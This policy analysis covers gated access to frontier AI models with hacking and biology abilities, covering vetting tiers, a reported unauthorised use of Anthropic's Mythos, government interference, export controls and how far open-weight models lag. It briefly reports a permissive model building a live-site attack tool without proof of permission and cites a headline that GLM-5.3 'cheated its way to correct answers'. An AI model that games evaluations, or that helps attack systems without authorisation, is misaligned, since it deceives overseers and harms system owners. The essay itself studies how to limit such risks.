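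The NSA had already warned on December 2 that discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*, and the US government called for a faster move to the new standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use, but saw no immediate threat, the news site The Record reported.

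Outsiders have to rely on such confirmations because they cannot check the findings themselves. In July, by contrast, Anthropic could publish two attacks without endangering anyone, because neither affected any system in use. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described one on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and one on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained on the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) that anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, but he thought the AES result much harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, but experts still have to decide whether the proof states the right theorem.

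Withholding a method protects people only while it stays secret. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report, cites the Financial Times as placing OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below the third of RAND's five security levels. At that level they can resist ordinary attacks but not spying by foreign states. A government that stole the method could use it without anyone knowing, and one that stole the model might find further weaknesses.

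This risk is the best reason for the NSA's reported request that both companies suspend their cryptography research. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) attributes the account to The New York Times and adds that the NSA did not immediately respond to questions. Every new weakness the companies find is another secret they have to protect, and a pause would limit the number of these secrets while others replace the affected algorithms.

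Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic cited Goldwasser in their statement and appear to be continuing their tests. The two rival companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which supports Goldwasser's argument because it suggests that a third company with comparable models could do the same.

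Continued research also tests the post-quantum replacements. If those standards had a similar weakness, a pause might let the whole internet adopt them before anyone noticed. In a July passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green wrote that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world is already choosing new ones. Green made an exception for the possibility that AI would undermine all the hard problems cryptographers rely on, which might leave nothing safe to move to.

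There is therefore a strong case for continuing the research, but not for releasing the models. The companies used models that the public could not access to find the weaknesses, and warned the government without giving attackers the same ability. They are now adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. In practice, these safeguards are a red line based on function, with the usual drawback that the model may refuse to help an independent cryptographer test a standard.

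### When the defensive argument holds

Defenders gain from a model if they can find, fix and replace the vulnerable software before attackers get a comparable ability. In symbols, with each period measured from the day defenders get the model:

> head start > time to find + time to fix + time to install

How long these steps take varies greatly, as the table shows.

| What needs protecting | Who can fix it | How the fix reaches users | Likely effect of giving everyone the model |
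|---|---|---|---|
| A major web browser | A large paid team | Automatic updates | Helps defenders after a short head start |
| A library that volunteers maintain | A few people with a backlog | Through every product that uses it | Helps attackers until the backlog shrinks |
| An old router or factory controller | Perhaps nobody | The owner replaces the device | Helps attackers |
| A widely used encryption algorithm | Standards bodies and every software maker | Years of replacement | Helps attackers until most systems have moved |
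| People exposed to a new pathogen | Vaccine makers and health services | Dose by dose | Helps attackers if it removes their laboratory obstacles |

The argument against restrictions is therefore strongest for a model whose abilities attackers can already get elsewhere. Withholding such a model gives defenders no head start and only slows their repairs. The argument is also strong for models that find flaws well but rarely turn them into attacks, since Mozilla and the customers of Anthropic's scanning tool fixed large numbers of flaws with such models.

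The case for opening a model to everyone is weakest when the model is clearly ahead of anything attackers have and repairs have barely begun. This was roughly the situation in April 2026, when opening Mythos Preview to everyone would have given attackers the same list of flaws as the maintainers, who also had to write patches. A restriction helps in that period only if people use the time to make systems safer. If maintainers patch 12% of the reported flaws before attackers catch up, the other 88% are as dangerous as they would have been without the delay, and money for maintainers might do more good than a longer restriction. If a router will never get a patch, extra time helps only if the owner replaces it or disconnects it from the internet.

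## Giving defenders access before everyone else

Gated access means releasing a model only to approved users, usually defenders, before or instead of releasing it to the public. It is the main way developers have tried to give defenders a dangerous ability without also giving it to attackers.

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, with 11 outside partners (including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase) and more than 40 other organisations. It committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). OpenAI runs a similar security programme, Daybreak, and separately vets users of GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for biology and drug research. It names some GPT-Rosalind customers, such as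 Amgen and Moderna, but its guides to the two programmes don't give the number of participants.

### Who qualifies, and how developers check

Anthropic chose Glasswing's partners mainly for their reach. It estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way makes good use of limited slots, because one fix to a popular browser protects everyone who installs the update, but hardly any hospital would qualify on its own.

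On October 6, Anthropic opened Mythos to a wider range of applicants through three tiers of access, and announced that Glasswing's members would move to the highest. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals, such as independent researchers and open-source maintainers, can apply only for the lowest tier. They need government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and business registration number.

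An applicant's purpose is harder to check than its identity. A company that wants its own staff to carry out break-in tests must document its security programme, name the team's leader, and provide professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report. These are good evidence that the team does real security work. But Anthropic relies largely on the company's word that someone with authority over each system will approve each test, and that the company runs background checks on its staff.

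Individuals who apply to Daybreak verify their identity and protect their account with a physical security key, according to OpenAI. The key makes the account much harder to steal, but it doesn't stop the owner from misusing it.

For biology, OpenAI examines the institution, because there is no equivalent of a network owner's permission. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) requires legitimate research with a clear public benefit, controls against misuse, and a secure environment restricted to approved users. Vetted organisations can also use OpenAI's general models for biology under a separate contract. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks them to name someone responsible for managing insider threats and to report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

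### What each tier unlocks

| Tier | Who can apply | What approved users may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analyse malware, respond to attacks and confirm reported flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Develop exploits and carry out authorised break-in tests |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Test critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
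| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Do defensive work with fewer refusals from some general models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Develop exploits and carry out authorised tests, using specialised hacking models |
| OpenAI: Rosalind Discovery | Organisations | Review literature, analyse data and plan experiments |
| OpenAI: Rosalind Research | Organisations that pass a further review | Do frontier biological research with more capable models |

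OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the access levels differ, using a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. When a user asked for a working exploit, the ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered ways to detect vulnerable versions. With the first level of trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a practice server to run it on, but refused to use it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, built a tool for attacking the live site and tried it on the practice server.

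The request to attack the live site included no proof of permission. At that level, protection against misuse came mostly from vetting and monitoring the user. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5.

Anthropic gives every approved user access to Mythos and varies the safeguards by tier. OpenAI varies both the safeguards and the models. Users of Daybreak Blue get the ordinary refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra, and organisations in Daybreak Red need separate approval to use the newest hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber. An independent researcher can therefore use Mythos with relaxed safeguards, but gets no more help with security work from GPT-6.2 Astra than any other customer.

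### What developers log

Anthropic normally keeps records of what approved users do, to look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention can use the programme internally without leaving such records. This protects trade secrets but makes a dishonest employee harder to catch. The records are valuable to an intruder, since they may describe flaws that a bank has not yet fixed. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

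OpenAI monitors lower-tier users of GPT-Rosalind more strictly than higher-tier users, according to its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. This makes sense if OpenAI knows less about lower-tier users, but the higher tier has the more capable models, so a vetting mistake there could do more harm.

### When wider release follows

Anthropic wrote on June 2 that general release of Mythos-level hacking abilities would require safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. When it released Fable 5 a week later, it avoided the problem by blocking security work that could also help attackers. OpenAI expects to broaden access as its identity checks and monitoring improve. It opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide in September, after limiting access to the United States in April.

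None of these conditions is measurable. A developer can keep a programme closed for years because its safeguards are imperfect, or open it early because a competitor has released something similar. A regulator could set a review date and require the developer to justify keeping the restriction after that, perhaps based on how many important flaws remained unfixed and whether attackers could already get a comparable model.

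### Defenders who are left out

Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged in June that its first group had under-represented power, water and healthcare. It also expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. If 200,000 need them, the roughly 200 partners in June were 0.1% of that total.

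The October tiers help maintainers and individual researchers, but small security companies still face obstacles. Without a recognised accreditation or similar proof, a testing firm can develop exploits with Mythos only if it has at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old, so a skilled consultant who works alone cannot qualify. Hospitals and small businesses often hire outside security firms, and those firms need Anthropic's separate approval before they use the programme for customers.

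A delay in granting access can matter as much as a refusal. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though Red Team decisions are taking longer because of demand. Attackers were exploiting the BeyondTrust flaw within four days of its disclosure. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait for a decision on a higher one. The lower tier lets them investigate an attack but not develop an exploit.

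### The unauthorised use of Mythos

On April 21, 2026, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from the AI training company Mercor.

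SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration, which is fairly strong evidence that it had access. The evidence that it did no harm is weaker. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the group had not used Mythos for cybersecurity purposes, but Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems, and it does not appear to have published the result. David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, was guessing when he said that China must already have got in too.

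The group reportedly got in through a contractor, so better vetting of Glasswing's partners would not have kept it out. The group still had access two weeks later, which suggests that monitoring was inadequate. But it used the model on someone else's servers and, as far as anyone has reported, did not copy the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of participants. If each organisation independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 22% for 50 organisations, 63% for 200 and over 99% for 1,000. A large programme should therefore plan for leaks and limit what each one can expose. Anthropic's caps on users and its rule that organisations replace their access keys at least every seven days both help with this.

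### When governments influence the choice

In late April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies to Glasswing, which would have brought the total to about 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* cites an unnamed official and gives security and computing capacity as the reasons. Some officials, including David Sacks, believed Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that "compute is not a constraint".

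About five weeks later, Anthropic announced an even larger expansion after consulting the government, so the objection probably only delayed the programme's growth. The security concern was reasonable, since every new member could leak access. But the government was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic, and no published rule explained when officials could object. Companies waiting for access could not tell whether they had failed a security test or were being kept out because of that dispute.

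European governments had even less influence. Britain's AISI tested Mythos in April, but only one of eight European national cybersecurity agencies that spoke to Politico confirmed talks with Anthropic. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that this agency, Germany's BSI, had not been able to test the model. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher quoted in The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, suggested that Anthropic might be choosing testers with a proven record to limit leaks and bureaucracy.

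Anthropic decided around the end of May to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The American export order of June 12 then blocked ENISA's access, although some early testers, including Cisco, kept the preview version (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). ENISA gained access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners (Euronews, 2026, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*), but not to the newer Mythos 5.1 (Techzine, *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*).

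Japan had more success getting access to Mythos. Its finance minister announced that the country's three largest banks would get it after US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave approval, the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported in *UE walczy o Mythosa. Amerykanie odcięli Europę od cybertarczy AI*.

Competition gives excluded governments some leverage. In May, while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos from the EU, OpenAI was offering the European Commission access to its latest model, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Competition could also tempt developers to give important customers access with weaker checks.

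Anthropic now reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. If a European company applied to test power grids in this tier, a foreign government would therefore help judge its application. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) describes a July action plan in which the European Commission complained that opaque processes often determine who can use frontier models. Published criteria, written reasons for refusals and an appeal to someone outside the company would address part of this complaint. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large projects like Glasswing.

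### Helping defenders without giving them the model

Many defenders need repaired software more than a model that can write exploits. Since August, Anthropic's scanning tool for businesses has run on Mythos 5. Customers get a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot give the model other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this carries much less risk than direct access to the model. The tool also saves customers from building their own harness. But a list of flaws can also help attackers, so the developer still has to stop people from scanning open-source code they have merely copied.

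A central body can also scan important software free of charge, as Anthropic has done with open-source projects. OpenAI does similar work with the security company Trail of Bits, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use of GPT-Rosalind to health agencies and researchers working on biological defence.

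Free scanning adds to maintainers' backlogs unless someone also pays for repairs. In August, Anthropic announced another $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software. Added to the original $100 million, that brings its credits to $135 million, about 34 times its $4 million in cash donations. A volunteer who takes a month off work to review patches that a model drafted using those credits can only be paid in cash.

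The executive order of June 2 set up another form of help, a clearinghouse for vulnerability reports. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle and promised repairs at unprecedented speed and scale. The Treasury, the Defense Department and CISA run it with companies that volunteer, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*.

In August, CISA and the Treasury introduced software that checks incoming vulnerability reports and removes duplicates before CISA opens a case (ExecutiveGov, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, 2026). If five companies using similar models find the same flaw, the maintainer of the affected software could receive one report instead of five.

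Gold Eagle mainly coordinates repairs and does not direct companies to make them. At its launch, the government had not specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Protecting that data matters because a central list of unpatched flaws would be an excellent target for spies. Experts consulted for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the official promises were overblown but expected the clearinghouse to help organisations decide what to fix first.

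### Proposals for tiered access

Researchers proposed alternatives to fully open or closed release long before Glasswing. Toh and Jain (2026) review several of them in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. Solaiman described release as a gradient, from models that only their developers can use to fully open ones. Shevlane proposed structured access, in which people use a model through a controlled interface so that the developer can enforce rules and withdraw access. Seger and colleagues recommended staged release or gated access for the most capable models.

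These proposals leave the decision to the developer. Toh and Jain would instead have independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, assign each system to one of three tiers:

- AI for Learning has deliberately limited abilities. Anyone can use it anonymously or download the weights.
- AI for Exploration is for research and development. Users register, and the checks become stricter as the system's abilities increase.
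- Full-Scale Frontier AI is open only to vetted organisations and purposes, with full records of use. Its weights stay private.

The independent body would rate a system's capability, its autonomy, the consequences of errors in its field, and its intended use and safety record. It would then assign the system to the highest tier that any of these ratings indicates. For example, a fairly weak model that controls a power station could belong in the top tier because of where it is used. Calling a powerful hacking model educational would not put it in the lowest tier.

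This rule stops a developer from offsetting a dangerous ability with a harmless stated purpose, but it classifies whole systems too broadly. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, which lets Anthropic sell Fable to the public and reserve Mythos for approved users. Under a strict reading, Toh and Jain's top tier would bar ordinary users from both, including people who only want help with their writing. A regulator could keep the independent classification but apply it separately to each combination of model and safeguards.

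### How to tell whether a programme works

The number of flaws found is a poor measure of success, because several later steps can fail. Suppose partners find 80% of the flaws that attackers would later find, maintainers fix half of those, and half the affected users install the fixes in time:

> 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2

The programme prevents only 20% of the possible exposure. Finding every flaw would raise this to 25%, while getting every user to install the fixes in time would raise it to 40%.

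Investigators could run a better test after attackers have obtained a comparable model. They could count how many of the flaws attackers then exploited had already been fixed because of the programme. They would also need to compare the result with similar software outside the programme, since the companies that join may be better at security anyway. If a programme had more qualified applicants than places, it could admit some by lottery and compare the break-ins they later suffered with those suffered by applicants still waiting.

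The developer should also publish how many applicants it rejected (by size and country), how often approved users misused the model, and how long it took to detect each leak. An outside auditor would have to check these figures, because a developer that looked less carefully for misuse would report less of it.

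## Whether a national line can hold when models spread worldwide

Restricting access to a model protects people only while attackers cannot get the same ability elsewhere. When the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, it seemed to assume that American companies would comply, that the technology would not leak and that nobody would replicate it, according to a column in India's Business Standard.

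An ability can get past a national restriction in four ways. A foreign developer can train a model that has it. Any developer that has such a model can publish the weights. A thief can steal a company's private weights, which can fit on a portable drive. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with 744 billion weights, takes up about 744 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Finally, a competitor can use distillation, which requires only the original model's answers. If a foreign company combines these routes by distilling a restricted American model and publishing the resulting weights, anyone in the world can download much of the restricted ability.

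### Encryption exports in the 1990s

The United States has tried to stop software from spreading before. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption as a munition, and in 1992 officials agreed to give quick export approval only to mass-market products with keys of up to 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997 a Berkeley graduate student found one in three and a half hours by trying values on about 250 networked computers.

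At the start of 1997 the government began allowing 56-bit exports by companies that promised to build in "key recovery", a way for officials to obtain the keys. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit one. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Officials dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products later that year.

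Foreign companies sold much stronger encryption than American companies were allowed to export. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, and at least 167 of them used strong algorithms. A law firm in Frankfurt could buy a product with 128-bit keys from a European supplier, so the export limit lost an American company the sale without weakening the firm's encryption. Supporters of PGP, a free encryption program, got around the rules by printing its source code in a book, exporting the book legally and scanning it abroad.

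In January 2000 the U.S. government let companies export retail encryption with keys of any length to most countries after a one-time review. People could post encryption source code online if they notified officials.

The limits did have an effect while they lasted. Many foreigners used the international versions of American browsers, which had weak encryption, because they were free and convenient. This presumably made the NSA's work easier. But the weak encryption also did lasting damage, because some websites still supported it in 2015, when researchers showed that an attacker could force modern browsers to use it.

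Encryption was unusually hard to contain because a competent programmer could write a strong product from published mathematics on an ordinary computer. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, so there are far fewer foreign suppliers and a government has more to control. However, once somebody publishes a model's weights, that model becomes as hard to contain as encryption was.

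### The weight-export rule of January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing power, said on Lawfare's podcast that no publicly known model had reached that figure. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the wider framework also aimed to close loopholes in cloud access and prevent the theft of weights.

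The rule exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. The second exemption avoided the main mistake of the encryption rules, because officials would not have spent effort restricting something that anyone could download. But it also meant that one developer anywhere could publish a powerful model and so exempt every weaker closed model.

On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it, so the rule's effectiveness was never tested. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* in June 2026 that the Trump administration was not enforcing the earlier controls on models but had introduced its own. Anthropic announced in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude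 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, so the 2025 rule might not have covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 even if it had been enforced.

### What GLM-5.2 matched and where it trailed

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 13, 2026, the day after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. CAISI dates the release of the weights to June 16. Many commentators concluded from the timing that the American restriction was pointless. Sivesind (2026) reported in *Alert* that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs, and quoted a security executive who said that American defenders now lacked tools their adversaries could use freely.

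The claim relied heavily on a test by the American security company Semgrep, which covered one kind of flaw, the insecure direct object reference. An online shop has this flaw if, for example, a customer viewing their invoice at a web address ending in 1041 can change the number to 1042 and see somebody else's invoice. To find the flaw in the code, a model has to notice that a permission check is missing.

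Semgrep scored the models with a measure called F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's reports that are correct) with recall (the share of the flaws it finds):

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GLM-5.2 scored 39%. A model that finds half the flaws and is right in a third of its reports would score 40%. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* gives 37% and 28% for two configurations of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI company Z.ai targets Anthropic's Claude Mythos* gives 32% for Opus 4.6 and 28% for Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Despite its title, Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) claims only that the best open-weight model beat Claude Opus 4.8 when models received just a prompt. Semgrep's purpose-built system scored between 53% and 61%.

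GLM-5.2 therefore did better than some Claude Opus models at finding one kind of flaw, for only about $0.17 per flaw found. But Mythos stood out mainly for its ability to exploit flaws once they were found. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was a big jump in this ability, and GLM-5.2 was far behind. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, against 57.2% for Mythos Preview. It also scored 41.7%, against 80.1%, at rewriting software in a different programming language.

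The gap in exploits closed over the summer. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in the joint assessment by CAISI and its British counterpart. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3 on the ExploitBench flaws, and the model built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. That difference is small enough to be chance. The security company Irregular also saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multistage attacks, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

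In May, Amodei warned that defenders had perhaps six to 12 months before comparable abilities became widely available. Sivesind thought GLM-5.2 had already proved this estimate wrong. That conclusion was premature, but GLM-5.3 arrived well before the six months were up.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Testers usually estimate the lag by finding the closed model whose performance is closest to an open-weight model's and comparing their release dates. The table's figure for GLM-5.3 comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI.

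| Tester | Open-weight model | Ability compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---:|
| AISI | Leading models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Attacks on practice networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Overall ability | 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Hacking | 6–7 months |

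A lag of four to seven months is a reasonable summary for the open-weight models. GLM-5.2 was further behind on long attacks than on short tasks, though AISI considers the evidence on long attacks weaker because it has fewer practice networks than short tasks. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

An average lag can be misleading for a particular red line. Less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 almost equalled it at building complete browser exploits, yet Barry's broader index puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. A regulator whose red line is complete exploits would care about the shorter figure.

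Attacks also cost less with open-weight models. AISI estimated that a long run on a practice network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but an attacker could make 71 attempts with it for the cost of one with Opus.

### What a head start is worth

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. A simple calculation shows how much they could do with it. If defenders always patch half of the remaining flaws in h days, then after t days the share still unpatched is:

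> share left = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 67 days before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. If defenders patch half of the remaining known flaws every 30 days, about 21% (0.5^(67 ÷ 30)) are left when GLM-5.2 is released. GLM-5.3 is the better comparison because it came much closer to Mythos Preview's ability. Its weights were released around August 28, 143 days after the Mythos Preview announcement.

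| Time to patch half the flaws | Left after 67 days (GLM-5.2) | Left after 143 days (GLM-5.3) | Left after 210 days |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 days | 21% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 60 days | 46% | 19% | 9% |
| 120 days | 68% | 44% | 30% |

An extra month's head start over attackers halves the number of unpatched flaws if defenders take 30 days to patch half of them, but cuts it by only about a sixth if they take 120 days. Doubling the patching time has the same effect as halving the head start. A restriction that delays attackers can therefore defeat its own purpose if it also keeps the model from defenders.

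Even 30 days is optimistic for some software. By November, roughly seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had patched about 12% of the open-source flaws the company had reported. At that pace, 96% would have remained unpatched after 67 days and 91% after 143. These estimates are too pessimistic because Anthropic sent many of the reports late in the period, but they suggest that volunteer projects patch more slowly than even the bottom row of the table assumes.

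An attacker's chance of having a working flaw can also be much higher than the share of flaws that remain. An attacker who finds ten of the original flaws at random has a 91% chance that at least one still works if 21% remain, and about a one-in-three chance if 4% remain. The calculation leaves out flaws that nobody had found in April, and patches that maintainers have written but users have not installed.

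### Restraint by Chinese developers

Several Chinese developers became more cautious in late 2026, although the case against national restrictions usually assumes that a foreign company will publish whatever an American one withholds. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, although Qwen is among the most downloaded families of open-weight models.

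These companies had their own reasons. The Chinese government had proposed in October to ban exports of certain hacking technology. The danger of open weights had also become clear that month, when researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said models would become capable enough at hacking, and soon at biology, to do real harm.

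Z.ai took a milder approach with GLM-5.3, delaying publication of the weights by two weeks. During the delay, it evaluated the model with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. Anthropic said an average serious flaw took about two weeks to patch, so the warnings probably helped some large companies but could not have helped many volunteer maintainers.

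Removing hacking material from the training data is more durable than a delay, because a model that never learned a skill is harder to misuse than one that refuses to use it. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that this approach balances cost and effectiveness well but isn't perfect. Someone who downloads the weights can train the model further on hacking material, and the model's general programming ability gives them a good starting point.

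DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 goes further than the others because it sets conditions in advance for publishing weights. Its main weakness is that DeepSeek can publish any model that falls below the strongest open-weight model already available, so if Z.ai publishes a more dangerous one, DeepSeek's limit rises too. Matching what people can already download might add little danger, but if a group of companies all had this policy, the least careful one would set the limit for the rest.

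Voluntary restraint fails if even one developer publishes a model with the dangerous ability. Suppose five developers could each publish such a model, and each independently has an 80% chance of holding back. The chance that all five hold back is only 33% (0.8^5). A national law that bound every developer in China would be much more effective than a separate promise from each. However, the Chinese draft would let companies publish restricted models after little more than a notification.

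### Where export controls can still work

Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer who advised on export controls, argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that these controls can still reduce risk after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is something that developers or users need and few suppliers can provide.

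Chips are the best-known example. FDD (2025), a Washington research institute that favours strict controls, argues that controls delay China's frontier models and give the United States time to deploy its own. It lists controls on access to chips, the networks that link them, advanced memory and technical knowledge about models. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party adds chipmaking machines. It found that China's weakness in these machines leaves it with inferior chips, dependence on foreign cloud computing and models that lag behind.

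The committee also found that Chinese companies bypass the chip controls by renting computing power from data centres abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described this in February as the easiest route, and noted that selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China also increases the supply of computing power there. A US rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad.

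If Moonshot is right, controls on computing power can lengthen the head start by months but are unlikely to do more. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing resources, but notes that DeepSeek responded with more efficient methods and still released highly competitive models. An article in Just Security similarly concludes that controls on chipmaking equipment impose real costs and delays but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

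Distillation also has a chokepoint, because a competitor needs a great many answers from the original model. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, and the suggestion remains unproven. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were on general sale, but only vetted organisations could use Mythos Preview, so a competitor would have found it much harder to collect answers from it. Gated access may therefore slow foreign developers down too. Account checks and limits on bulk use would help protect models that anyone can buy.

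The developer's own security is the main barrier to theft of model weights. An export law adds little, because spies who break into a company's servers bypass the licensing process. Requiring developers to secure dangerous weights before training finishes would do more.

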